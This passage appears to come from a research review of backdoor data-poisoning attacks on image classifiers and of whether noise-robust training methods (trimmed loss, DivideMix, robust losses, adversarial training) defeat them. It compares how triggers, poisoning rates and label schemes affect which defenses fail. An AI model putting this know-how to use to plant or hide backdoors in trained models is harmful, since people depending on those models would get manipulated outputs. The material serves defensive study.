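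A ratio above 1,000 requires $p_o$ below about 0.03% or above about 99.97%. With a dirty-label attack, a large ratio plausibly means that the original branch still recognizes the dog and gives the label "cat" a very low probability. With a clean-label attack, the picture does show a cat, so the original branch may be giving the correct label a probability close to 100%. The most extreme ratios are therefore weaker evidence than the attack success rates that the shortcut captured the backdoor.

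The shortcut differs from the original branch in more than depth. Each of its layers has an attention module, which learns to emphasize some regions of a picture and suppress others. This could help the shortcut find a patch quickly. Without the module, the complete defense still reduced the success rates of BadNets and Blend to about 0%, but the rates for WaNet and Dynamic rose from about 1% to 81% and 88%. Attention is apparently unnecessary for fixed patterns, but this test measured the final model, not which branch learned the trigger first.

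The shortcut's advantage fades as training continues because the original branch eventually learns the backdoor too. The defense, Trapping and Removing, adds losses that push the two branches toward different predictions and deletes the shortcut after training. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it lowered the average success rate of ten attacks from 94.5% to 0.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.4%. Without the extra losses, the average success rate of five attacks in a test with WRN-16-1 was 91%.

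They also designed triggers to be hard for the shortcut to learn. The attack partly worked on the model used to design the triggers, but when they trained a new model with the defense, the shortcut again learned the poisoned pictures early, and the attack's final success rate was 0.01%. Making a trigger reliably hard for shallow networks to learn is evidently difficult, at least with this method.

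In the paper, models learned backdoors faster on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which favors sharing as the explanation. The two datasets have the same number of training pictures, but CIFAR-100 has 500 per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000. At the same poisoning rate, the trigger therefore appears on equally many pictures in both datasets, while each class's own features appear on a tenth as many in CIFAR-100. The linear illustration predicts that, at a poisoning rate of 10%, the trigger strength $b/a$ needed for poisoned examples to lead falls from 0.89 with ten classes to 0.08 with a hundred. The clean task also becomes harder with more classes, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of sharing.

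### Triggers that vary from picture to picture

If networks need an identical pattern to learn a backdoor early, they should learn variable triggers late. The main examples of variable triggers are WaNet, Dynamic (also called input-aware) and ISSBA, which uses an encoder network to hide a different faint pattern in every picture. The evidence is mixed. Guan and colleagues found that networks learned Dynamic poisons about as early as fixed patches, but learned WaNet poisons later.

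These triggers are more alike than they look. *WaNet* (2021) warps all of a model's poisoned pictures with the same field, a map of how far to shift each part of a picture. The pixel changes differ only because the pictures differ. Across eight models, each with its own random field, the attack success rate averaged 99.4%. The attack can therefore work with many different fields, as long as each model's poisoned pictures share one.

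A training option in WaNet, rather than complexity, could explain its slowness. In this "noise mode", the attacker warps additional pictures in other ways and leaves their labels correct. In the experiments with the two-branch network, these pictures made up 20% of the training set, and the poisoned ones made up 10%. Since two thirds of all warped pictures had correct labels, warping in general was a poor predictor of the target class, and the network had to recognize one particular warp.

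*Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to isolating the effect of a trigger that varies from picture to picture. It compares WaNet and ISSBA with fixed versions, made by taking the pixel changes from one poisoned picture and adding them to all the others. It tests three fixed versions of each attack on 100 ImageNet classes.

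The fixed versions had higher attack success rates at every poisoning rate, by more than 30 percentage points at low rates such as 1%. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model of a network, expected confidence in the target class is at least as high with a fixed trigger as with a variable one.

The comparison supports the idea that an identical pattern matters, but the triggers also differ in simplicity. A fixed pattern is a single direction that a linear classifier can detect, while a warp that depends on the picture is not. The experiment also measured final success rather than learning speed, and it used networks already trained on the full ImageNet collection. *SoK* (2023) has the same limitation. It found that ISSBA and WaNet need more poisoned pictures than BadNets, with success rates of at most 50% and 12% when the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the data.

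*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) added up a network's uncertainty about each training picture over many epochs. With Blend, the uncertainty fell rapidly for poisoned pictures, so their totals were low. With WaNet, the totals alone did not reliably separate poisoned pictures from clean ones. This fits with networks learning WaNet poisons later, but WaNet's warp is also harder for a linear classifier to detect than Blend's fixed overlay, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variation in the trigger.

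Whether two triggers count as the same also depends on the network. Wu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a patch in one corner and tested them with the patch elsewhere. A backdoor trained with the patch in the top left corner also responded to a patch in the top right, but not to one in either bottom corner. This pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100.

### One trigger with several labels

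An attacker can also put the same simple pattern in every poisoned picture but vary the labels. In an all-to-all attack, each poisoned picture gets the label of the next class in a fixed order, so a dog with the patch might be labeled a frog, and a frog with the patch a horse. In an untargeted attack, each poisoned picture gets a random label.

In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) used BadNets and WaNet triggers with all three kinds of labeling and tracked a ResNet-18 through its first ten epochs on CIFAR-10. With one target class, the attack success rate quickly approached 100%. With the other two kinds of labeling, it stayed below clean accuracy and was close to zero for the untargeted attacks.

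The untargeted result is expected if the labels are uniformly random. The trigger then contains no information about the labels, even though it is conspicuous and appears on thousands of pictures. Unless the network memorizes individual pictures, its average loss on these pictures cannot fall below 2.30, which is where an untrained ten-class network starts.

The all-to-all result is harder to interpret, because the network can give an image of a dog the next class's label only if it recognizes the dog. The attack success rate would therefore tend to stay below clean accuracy even if the network learned the trigger immediately.

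In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) varied the number of target classes while keeping the same white 3×3 square as the trigger. They divided the source classes into groups and gave each group its own target class. The attack success rate fell as the number of targets rose. They argue that a backdoor with several targets is not necessarily easier to learn than the clean task. However, success rates alone are not evidence of which of the two the network learned first.

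The linear illustration predicts a slower start with more targets. With $X$ equally common target classes, a share $p/X$ of the training examples pulls a given target's logit up along the trigger, and the remaining poisoned examples push it down. The trigger term becomes

$$p\,b\Big(\frac{1}{X}-\frac{1}{K}\Big).$$

The table uses the earlier values of $K=10$, $a=1$, $b=4$ and a poisoning rate of 5%, for which clean examples start at a speed of 0.085. The last column gives the success rates that Wang and colleagues measured at a poisoning rate of 0.2%.

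| Target classes | Predicted starting speed of poisoned examples | Measured attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 87.8% |
| 2 | 0.075 | Below 72% |
| 5 | 0.015 | 50.7% |
| 10 | −0.005 | 43.8% |

With two targets, the poisoned examples in the illustration are already learned more slowly at first than the clean ones. With ten targets, the trigger term is zero, and the loss on a poisoned dog example initially rises, as it would for an ordinary labeling error.

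A linear classifier cannot learn the all-to-all rule. To classify clean pictures correctly, it must score each true class above the next class. To follow the backdoor, it must score the next class higher when the trigger is present, so the trigger must reverse all ten of these comparisons. But the trigger changes each class's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the picture. Around the full circle of classes, the resulting changes to the ten comparisons sum to zero, so the trigger cannot reverse them all. The patch is still small and easy to detect, but the rule requires the network to combine it with the picture's class.

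These experiments show that a simple, shared pattern isn't always enough to make poisoned pictures easy to learn. Adding target classes increases both the variety of labels and the complexity of the rule, so the experiments don't show which of the two is the main obstacle.

Another result from Wang and colleagues does support the complexity explanation. They kept the trigger and the number of target classes the same but grouped similar source classes together, such as cats with dogs, and chose targets that looked very different from the sources. This raised the attack success rate by 6.7% on average on CIFAR-10 and by 16.4% on CIFAR-100. The most likely reason is that the rule was easier to learn. Again, they measured final success, not learning order.

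### Complicated triggers with one label

The opposite case is a complicated trigger that all the poisoned pictures share. If a trigger must be simple to be learned early, a network should learn this one late. Zhu and colleagues used an attribute as the trigger, for example a purple "hi-top" hairstyle that an image editor adds to photographs of faces. The pixel changes differ for every face, but all the poisoned pictures have the same hairstyle and label.

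The hairstyle attack changed no labels and poisoned 80% of the target class. With a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on faces, it succeeded on 80.6% of test pictures. Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack, which uses a fixed black-and-white pattern, succeeded on 4.6%. A complicated shared trigger can therefore be more effective than a simple one, but the hairstyle also changes much more of the picture. Zhu and colleagues did not report when the network learned the trigger.

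In earlier experiments, networks learned DFST's change of image style within two epochs and the Composite attack's combination of ordinary image features within ten. These results suggest that networks can learn a trigger early even if it isn't a small patch or a fixed overlay. However, neither result shows that networks learn complex triggers early. A change of style may be simple for a convolutional network, which can detect colors and textures in its first layers.

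### High-frequency images and high-frequency functions

Early backdoor learning appears to conflict with networks' known bias toward learning low frequencies first. Rahaman and colleagues reported this bias, and *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites their work as evidence of simplicity bias. Yi Zeng and colleagues reported in 2021 that many triggers add high-frequency content to a picture, such as sharp edges or fine patterns, so networks should learn those triggers late.

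The two findings mostly don't conflict, because "frequency" means different things in them. Rahaman and colleagues studied the frequency of functions, which is high when a function's output changes rapidly as its input changes. The other finding is about images, where high frequency means that brightness changes rapidly from one pixel to the next.

If the trigger $t$ is a fine checkered pattern, it has the highest possible image frequency, but a network can detect it by computing $t\cdot x$, a linear function that changes steadily as more of the pattern is added to the picture. Conversely, overall brightness has the lowest image frequency, but if the label alternated between "cat" and "dog" with every small increase in brightness, the network would need a high-frequency function. This is the slab problem of Shah and colleagues.

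Convolutional networks also readily use fine image detail. The 2022 paper cites an experiment by Jo and Bengio in which filtering certain frequencies out of the training images sharply reduced test accuracy.

The objection is stronger for faint triggers. If the trigger barely changes a picture, the network's output must switch from "dog" to "cat" over a very short distance, which requires a steeper function. A preference for low-frequency functions therefore predicts that networks learn faint triggers later, which matches the loss curves of Wu and colleagues.

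*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) suggests another reason why strength matters. It found that networks first use the features with the greatest variance in the raw data, such as color in a set of colored digits. In the linear illustration, a trigger on a share $p$ of the pictures adds variance $p(1-p)b$ along its direction, so this measure of simplicity already depends on how many pictures share the trigger.

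### Backdoors as the strongest feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, treat a trigger as one feature among many and compare it with other features that appear on equally many examples. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output on examples with feature $\phi$ when the training set contains $k$ other examples with that feature. The output here is the margin, which is higher when the network favors the assigned label more clearly. The strength of the feature is

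$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k),$$

the improvement from one more such example. Photographs of a rare dog breed form a strong feature by this definition, since each new one helps the network recognize the others. Pictures with some grass form a weak one.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the central assumption that the trigger is stronger than any other feature with the same number of examples. They trained 100,000 small networks per setting on random subsets of poisoned CIFAR-10 data and estimated how much each example contributed to the trigger's strength. In seven of eight settings, this estimate ranked poisoned examples above clean ones at least 97% of the time.

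The exception was an attack with a 5% poisoning rate, where the figure was 61%. Each random subset contained half the data, including about 1,250 poisoned pictures, which was enough for the networks to learn the trigger so well that more examples made no difference. With smaller subsets, the figure rose to 99%.

These results suggest that triggers have an advantage beyond the number of pictures that share them. But the definition of strength does not separate the effect of an easily detected pattern from that of a consistent label. It also describes fully trained networks, so a feature could be strong in this sense and still be learned after the clean classes.

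Khaddaj and colleagues also argue that nothing intrinsic distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet photos without changing any labels, and the trained model tended to classify other animals with hats as cats. Unmodified data can also contain such features. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier output "tennis ball", and adding antlers can make a CIFAR-10 classifier output "deer".

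If this is right, networks should also learn a natural feature early if it is strong and common enough. The examples containing that feature may well have correct labels, so early learning is not evidence of an attack.

### An experiment that would vary both

None of these studies varies simplicity and sharing independently while also measuring learning order. An experiment could do this by putting the same kind of pattern on every training picture and changing only the rule that connects it to the label.

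For example, a researcher could add eight small marks, each black or white, to every CIFAR-10 picture. In 5% of the pictures, an odd number of the first $k$ marks would be white, and these pictures would all be labeled "cat". The rest would have an even number of white marks among the first $k$ and keep their correct labels. With $k=1$, the color of one mark identifies the poisoned pictures. With $k=3$, the network must combine three marks, because any one or two of them give no information about whether a picture is poisoned. The number of poisoned pictures, the size of the marks and the target label all stay the same as $k$ increases. *Sometimes less is more* uses rules of this kind, called parities, to control availability.

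To vary how many poisoned pictures share a trigger, the researcher could divide the 2,500 poisoned pictures among ten unrelated sets of marks. Another run with one set and 250 poisoned pictures would show whether any slowdown comes from the variety of triggers or from having fewer examples of each. The training set should also include randomly mislabeled pictures whose marks follow the even rule, so that both kinds of wrong label compete in the same network.

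If sharing is enough, the network should learn the poisoned pictures before the clean ones at every value of $k$. If simplicity is also necessary, this lead should disappear as $k$ increases. The network might still learn the poisoned pictures well before the random errors, since one rule fits all the poisoned pictures. Sharing would then explain why networks learn backdoors before other wrong labels, and simplicity would explain why they learn them before correct ones.

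## Tests of noise-robust training on poisoned data

Most noise-robust training methods treat the examples that a network is slow to learn as probably mislabeled. They therefore weaken a backdoor trigger that the network learns late and protect one that it learns early. Published tests broadly agree with this. Noise-robust methods stopped several attacks that used 100 or 250 poisoned images, while small-loss selection mostly failed at poisoning rates of 15% or more. However, few of these tests recorded when the network learned the poisoned images.

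The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes dirty-label attacks as "naturally amenable" to defenses that check whether labels match their pictures. That is true if the checking model has never trained on the trigger, as with the classifier that Turner and colleagues trained on 1,024 clean pictures. But noise-robust methods usually judge the labels with the same network that is training on the poisoned data.

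### One selection step

Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples, 2,500 of them poisoned (5%), and small-loss selection keeps the 40,000 examples with the lowest loss. The table compares the two extreme cases, in which the model learns the poisoned examples before all the others or after them.

| | Poisoned examples learned first | Poisoned examples learned last |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples kept | 2,500 | 0 |
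| Clean examples kept | 37,500 | 40,000 |
| Clean examples discarded | 10,000 | 7,500 |
| Poisoning rate after selection | 6.25% | 0% |

If the network learns the poisoned examples first, selection keeps all of them and raises the poisoning rate from $p$ to $p/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the data kept. For example, keeping 80% of the data raises the rate from 5% to 6.25%, which is worse than not selecting at all. If the network learns the poisoned examples last, selection removes all of them as long as it discards at least as many examples as the attacker poisoned.

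Now suppose that 7,500 of the other examples have random wrong labels, which the network learns last. If it learns the poisoned examples first, selection discards all 7,500 random errors and keeps all 2,500 poisoned examples. Accuracy on clean test pictures would probably improve, so the method would appear to have worked.

Real learning orders are less extreme. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, Guan and colleagues found 72% to 91% of the poisoned pictures in the lowest-loss tenth of the data, depending on the attack. Keeping the lowest-loss 80% at that point would have retained at least that many of them.

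### Iterative trimmed loss

Shen and Sanghavi report the clearest evidence for the opposite order. Their method looks for the parameters $w$ and the subset $S$ of the training data that together give the lowest total loss:

$$\min_{w}\;\min_{|S|=\lfloor\alpha n\rfloor}\;\sum_{i\in S}\ell_i(w).$$

Solving this exactly is impractical, so the method alternates between selecting the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the lowest current loss and training a randomly initialized network on them. Each round selects from the full training set, so an example discarded in one round can return in the next.

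The method assumes that networks learn good examples first. Shen and Sanghavi base this on accuracy curves from four settings:

- CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors
- CIFAR-10 with 40% systematic label errors, where all the errors in a class have the same wrong label
- a picture-generating model trained on a mixture of 70% handwritten digits and 30% clothing pictures, with the clothing as the bad data
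- CIFAR-10 with 250 backdoor examples

In all four, the model was more accurate on the good examples early in training.

The curve for systematic errors helps separate the effect of a shared label from that of a shared trigger. Mislabeled examples from the same class all received the same wrong label, but the pictures had no added pattern, and the network learned them after the clean ones. The linear illustration also predicts this order. Trimming worked well on these errors too, raising test accuracy from 62% to 81%, compared with 90% for a network trained only on the clean examples. However, each class had a different wrong label, so the curve doesn't show what happens when every error has the same label.

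The backdoor test used pictures from one class that were marked with an X or L shape and given the label of another class. The 250 poisoned pictures amounted to 5% of the target class, or about 0.5% of the training set. With $\alpha$ set to 0.98, each round discarded about 1,000 examples, four times the number of poisoned ones.

| True class → target class | Trigger | Attack success rate, ordinary training | Attack success rate, trimmed loss |
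|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile → bird | X | 97.5% | 0.1% |
| Truck → deer | X | 96.3% | 0.6% |
| Frog → airplane | L | 98.1% | 1.3% |
| Bird → ship | L | 97.9% | 1.2% |

A noise-robust method that relied on mislabeled examples being learned last removed the backdoor almost completely, and clean accuracy changed by about half a percentage point at most. This result is an exception to the claim that networks learn backdoors first. The low poisoning rate is a plausible reason, since in the linear illustration only a very strong trigger would be learned first at such a rate.

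The defense also stopped training early in the first four rounds and ran only the last in full. Shen and Sanghavi report that the filtering was poor without early stopping, probably because a large network can fit the clean and the poisoned pictures together. The trimmed loss can then be close to zero whether or not $S$ contains the poisoned pictures, so it no longer separates them from clean ones. The poisoned pictures have a higher loss only when the network has learned the classes but not yet the trigger.

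Shen and Sanghavi's convergence proofs don't cover this case. They concern simpler models trained on data with errors only in the outputs, and those errors conflict with the rule that fits the clean data. A trigger removes the conflict, because the network can follow one rule for pictures with the trigger and another for pictures without it. Shen and Sanghavi leave open the question of when networks would fail to learn clean examples first.

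### Co-teaching and DivideMix

Co-teaching trains two networks with the same architecture. In each batch, each network picks its lowest-loss examples for the other to train on. This exchange is meant to stop a network from reinforcing its own selection errors, and it helps when the two networks make different errors. If both learn the same trigger early, each will pick poisoned examples for the other.

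*DivideMix* (2020) also uses two networks, but it replaces the fixed selection share with a statistical model of the losses. After a short period of ordinary training, it fits a mixture of two bell curves to the losses of all the examples and treats the curve with the lower average as the clean group. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the sizes of the low-loss and high-loss groups and $N_1$ and $N_2$ their bell curves, an example with loss $\ell$ belongs to the clean group with probability

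$$\frac{\pi_1 N_1(\ell)}{\pi_1 N_1(\ell)+\pi_2 N_2(\ell)}.$$

Suppose the low-loss group contains 60% of the examples, with an average loss of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the high-loss group has an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. A poisoned picture that the network has already learned, with a loss of 0.02, then gets a 99.6% probability of having a correct label. A randomly mislabeled picture with a loss of 2.5 gets a probability of almost zero.

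DivideMix drops the labels it flags as wrong but keeps the pictures, and it trains on the networks' own predictions instead. If the networks haven't learned the trigger, a poisoned dog picture labeled "cat" gets the label "dog" back, and training on it teaches them to ignore the trigger. If they have already learned the trigger, the picture keeps the label "cat". The second network adds little in either case. In five CIFAR-10 tests with ordinary label errors, it raised the best accuracy by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points over a single network that divided the data by its own loss.

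DivideMix and Co-teaching are both sensitive to the kind of label error. *BadLabel* (2023) chooses which labels to corrupt, and how, so that the losses on clean and mislabeled examples become hard to distinguish. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, DivideMix reached 95.1% accuracy when the errors were random and 58.4% when they were chosen this way. Co-teaching reached 84.8% and 56.8%. These tests used no backdoor trigger, so they show only how much the two methods depend on clean and mislabeled examples having different losses.

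*Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested DivideMix with shared patterns as well as label errors. Unlike backdoors, the attacks in the paper add faint patterns to every training picture to make the network useless on unaltered pictures. In some of these attacks, all the pictures of a class get the same pattern, which makes the pattern similar to a trigger for that class.

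When each class had a fixed random-noise pattern, DivideMix did worse than ordinary training in eight of nine tests across three datasets and three kinds of label error. On CIFAR-10 with 60% random label errors, it reached 13% accuracy, close to chance, while ordinary training reached 40%. With the same dataset and label errors, DivideMix reached 71% against one attack that varied the pattern from picture to picture.

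A possible reason is that DivideMix corrected the labels as intended. If the patterns follow the true classes, correcting the labels makes each pattern a better predictor, so the network can predict the labels while learning less about what the pictures show. The results therefore suggest that cleaning labels gives no protection against a shared pattern, but they don't show that DivideMix selects pictures with wrong labels.

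None of these experiments tested Co-teaching or DivideMix on a backdoored training set with a poisoning rate of 5% or more. The claim that both methods would fail at such rates is an inference from how they work and from the loss curves of Li and colleagues.

### Early stopping and early-learning regularization

Early stopping ends training when accuracy on held-out pictures peaks, before the network memorizes the random errors, but it leaves in place a backdoor learned before then. In the BadNets run of Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, the backdoor was fully effective well before clean accuracy peaked. Stopping earlier would have lowered clean accuracy without guaranteeing that the network avoided the backdoor. Held-out accuracy also doesn't reveal the backdoor, because the held-out pictures normally contain no trigger.

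A proof by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak implies the same weakness. They showed that a network first learns the majority label of each tight cluster of inputs. If the trigger is strong enough for the poisoned pictures to form their own cluster, that cluster's majority label is the attacker's, and the network should learn it early.

Early-learning regularization, which Liu, Razavian and colleagues proposed alongside their proof for linear classifiers, continues training but ties the network to its earlier predictions. For each picture it keeps a running average $t_i$ of the network's past output probabilities, and it adds a second term to the loss:

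$$\ell_i + \lambda\log\big(1-f(x_i)\cdot t_i\big).$$

The added term is lower when the current output $f(x_i)$ agrees with the average. For a randomly mislabeled dog image, the average usually favors "dog" because the network recognized the dog before memorizing the wrong label, so the term resists that memorization. It would equally resist a trigger learned late. But for a poisoned dog image that the network classified as a cat within two epochs, the average soon favors "cat", and the term helps preserve the backdoor.

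### Robust losses

Robust losses need neither selection nor a memory of past predictions. They reduce the influence of examples whose labels the network considers unlikely. If $f_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the assigned label, mean absolute error is $1-f_y$, and generalized cross entropy is

$$\frac{1-f_y^{\,q}}{q}.$$

As $q$ approaches zero, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and at $q=1$ it equals mean absolute error. An example raises the logit of its assigned label with strength $f_y^{\,q}(1-f_y)$, as the following table shows.

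| Probability of the assigned label | Cross-entropy | $q=0.7$ | $q=0.9$ | Mean absolute error | $q=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.0079 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 0.00003 |

An untrained ten-class network gives every label a probability of about 0.1, so a robust loss initially weakens the pull of all examples equally and shouldn't change which group leads. The loss makes a difference once one group is ahead. Suppose the network gives the assigned label a probability of 0.5 on poisoned pictures and still only 0.1 on clean ones. With cross-entropy, each clean picture has the stronger pull, 0.9 against 0.5. With the robust loss at $q=0.9$, each poisoned picture does, 0.27 against 0.11. The robust loss therefore extends an early lead that cross-entropy would reduce.

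The same property makes a trigger harder to learn if the network is slow to pick it up. After the network has learned to recognize dogs, it may give the label "cat" a probability of 0.001 on a poisoned dog. With cross-entropy, the gradient from that picture is then almost at its maximum, which is how the network eventually learns a rare trigger. With $q=0.9$, the gradient is about 500 times smaller.

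Mean absolute error takes this too far for difficult tasks. In one CIFAR-100 run with 40% label errors, training accuracy stayed below 10% on both correctly and wrongly labeled pictures. *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* proposes increasing $q$ steadily during training, from 0.8 for CIFAR-10 or 0.6 for CIFAR-100 to 1.5. The lower starting value lets the network learn quickly while it is fitting mostly correct labels. Once $q$ passes 1, an added term rewards higher confidence in whichever class the network already predicts.

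The paper also tests the loss against two backdoor attacks, one with a local trigger and one with a global trigger, using 100 poisoned pictures among 50,000 (0.2%). The table gives attack success rates averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and trigger | Cross-entropy | Generalized cross entropy | Dynamics-aware loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, local | 99.91% | 0.68% | 0.23% |
| CIFAR-10, global | 68.16% | 38.55% | 29.50% |
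| CIFAR-100, local | 96.07% | 98.84% | 0.40% |
| CIFAR-100, global | 49.36% | 29.45% | 16.95% |

Accuracy on clean pictures was 1 to 3 percentage points lower with the robust losses. The paper attributes the protection to the network learning such a rare trigger late. It reports no separate loss curves for the poisoned pictures. However, the table of pulls supports the explanation, since a robust loss should block only a trigger that the network learns slowly at first.

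The global trigger's results are harder to explain. It was less effective than the local trigger with cross-entropy, yet on CIFAR-10 more of its effect survived both robust losses. On CIFAR-100 this was true only of the dynamics-aware loss, while generalized cross entropy weakened the global trigger and left the local one at full strength. One untested explanation is that a pattern that changes much of a dog picture may lower the probability the network assigns to "dog". The probability of "cat" would then stay higher, and the poisoned picture would keep more of its influence on training.

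### Does the size of the target class matter?

With the local trigger, generalized cross entropy stopped the attack on CIFAR-10 but had no effect on CIFAR-100, although both training sets had 100 poisoned pictures. One possible reason is that CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training pictures per class, so 100 poisoned pictures are ten times as many relative to the size of a class.

| Experiment | Poisoned pictures | Relative to the size of one class | Result |
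|---|---|---|---|
| Robust losses, CIFAR-10, local trigger | 100 | 2% | Both losses stop the attack |
| Trimmed loss, CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5% | Clean pictures learned first, trimming stops the attack |
| Robust losses, CIFAR-100, local trigger | 100 | 20% | Only the dynamics-aware loss stops the attack |
| Loss curves of Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 100% | Poisoned pictures learned first |

The results correlate with this share. The linear illustration suggests why, since with 100 poisoned pictures, the trigger strength $b/a$ needed for an early lead falls from about 55 with ten classes to about 5 with a hundred. This explanation is a conjecture based on four experiments that also differ in their triggers and networks.

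*DP-InstaHide* (2021) provides some related evidence from a baseline attack that patched pictures of the target class. The attack succeeded 45.6% of the time with 10% of the class patched and 98.3% of the time with the whole class patched. The number of patched pictures rose along with their share, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The paper also measured final success rather than learning order.

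The value of $q$ is another possible cause. The value that worked best against label noise was 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100. If the backdoor tests used the same values, a poisoned picture whose label the model gave a probability of 0.001 would have influenced training about four times as strongly on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10.

The success of the dynamics-aware loss also makes it unlikely that the network learned the CIFAR-100 trigger first. With the tuned settings, $q$ starts at 0.6 and takes about 17 of the 150 epochs to reach 0.7. During those epochs, the loss gives poorly fitted trigger examples more influence than generalized cross entropy does. If the network had learned the trigger then, the later increase in $q$ would have tended to preserve it, because well-fitted examples keep most of their influence. But the final attack success rate was 0.40%. The network probably learned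 the trigger slowly at first on CIFAR-100 too, and generalized cross entropy with a fixed $q$ of 0.7 was too weak to keep the network from learning it later in training.

A direct test would compare training on the full CIFAR-10 training set with training on only 500 pictures per class, keeping the trigger, the 100 poisoned pictures and $q$ the same. The smaller set would also have a higher poisoning rate, so the test would need a third run with 500 pictures per class and ten poisoned pictures, which restores the original rate of 0.2%.

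### Direct tests at high poisoning rates

Liu (2022), in *Robust Learning of Deep Neural Networks Under Data Corruption*, tested small-loss selection at poisoning rates from 15% to 45%. This method keeps the lowest-loss examples in each batch, and Liu set the fraction kept to the true proportion of clean examples. Liu also tested two other noise-robust methods, Provable Robust Learning (PRL) and Bootstrap. PRL ranks examples by the length of the loss gradient at the network's output, which is small when the network confidently predicts the assigned label. Bootstrap replaces each label with a weighted average of the label and the network's prediction.

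The attacks used either a 3×3 checkerboard patch or a faint noise overlay. The table gives the share of triggered CIFAR-10 test pictures that the network assigned to their true class, so higher is better. The lower half shows results after adding adversarial training, which trains the network on pictures with small changes chosen to increase its loss.

| Training method | Patch, 15% | Patch, 25% | Patch, 45% | Overlay, 15% | Overlay, 25% | Overlay, 45% |
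|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Small-loss selection | 35% | 11% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| PRL | 82% | 46% | 18% | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Bootstrap | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Adversarial training alone | 67% | 64% | 51% | 65% | 57% | 35% |
| Small-loss selection + adversarial | 78% | 22% | 14% | 75% | 52% | 35% |
| PRL + adversarial | 80% | 78% | 59% | 80% | 77% | 50% |
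| Bootstrap + adversarial | 3% | 3% | 3% | 25% | 33% | 6% |

The noise-robust methods mostly failed on their own. Small-loss selection also reduced accuracy on clean pictures, from 85% to 70% with the patch at a 25% poisoning rate. This drop would be expected if the method kept poisoned pictures and discarded clean ones. At that rate, keeping all the poisoned pictures would mean discarding a third of the clean ones.

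PRL did well against the patch at 15%, but at 25% its results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. This could happen if selection magnifies small early differences, so that a slight early lead for either group decides the outcome.

Bootstrap is the closest of these methods to early-learning regularization, since both rely on the network's own predictions. It gave no protection at any poisoning rate. Once the network predicts "cat" for a poisoned dog image, averaging that prediction with the label "cat" leaves the training target unchanged.

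These results are better evidence about the methods than about the learning order. Liu's attacks had several target classes, and in the linear illustration a trigger with ten equally common targets gives the poisoned examples no early advantage. Training also ran for 100 epochs without early stopping. The network may therefore have learned the clean pictures first and the backdoor later, and once it had learned both, the loss no longer separated them. Shen and Sanghavi's method also filtered poorly without early stopping, at a much lower poisoning rate.

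### Adding adversarial training

Liu argues for combining the methods because a poisoned picture has two faults, a trigger and a wrong label. If the trigger is small and the network's output cannot change much under small changes to the picture, adding the trigger can't change the output from "dog" to "cat". A poisoned picture of a dog is then just a mislabeled picture, which a noise-robust method can handle. Adversarial training should therefore remove the feature that lets the network fit poisoned pictures early.

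A theorem expresses this as a limit on the loss for triggered pictures with their true labels, which holds with high probability:

$$R_{\text{trigger}} \le R_{\text{train}} + L\,(2\tau+\epsilon\tau) + \Gamma.$$

Here $R_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on the slightly altered training images with their true labels, $\tau$ is the maximum size of the trigger, and $\epsilon$ is the poisoning rate. $L$ measures how quickly the loss can change as the image changes, and $\Gamma$ is the usual allowance for the difference between training and test data. The noise-robust method is meant to reduce $R_{\text{train}}$, and adversarial training is meant to reduce $L$.

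The combination with PRL did best in every column of the table except the patch at 15%, where PRL alone did slightly better. It lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85% to 80% at a rate of 15%. On CIFAR-100, Bootstrap with adversarial training also worked against the patch at that rate, correctly classifying 45% of triggered pictures and 48% of clean ones.

There is reason to doubt the explanation, though. The defense worked against the patch attack, which doesn't meet the theorem's assumption of a small trigger. A black-and-white patch can change a pixel by nearly its full range, while the experiments allowed changes of at most 0.05 per pixel.

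In a follow-up test, Liu applied PRL in only one of the two steps of adversarial training, with the patch at a rate of 15%. When PRL was used only to choose the changes to the pictures, the network classified 81% of triggered pictures correctly. When it was used only to update the network, the figure was 3%, far below the 67% for adversarial training alone. This result is also puzzling, because the argument suggests that removing wrong labels from the updates should matter most.

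The method also needs an estimate of the poisoning rate. When Liu always assumed a rate of 50%, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 68% when the true rate was 15%. When the true rate was 45%, the network correctly classified only 27% of pictures with the patch.

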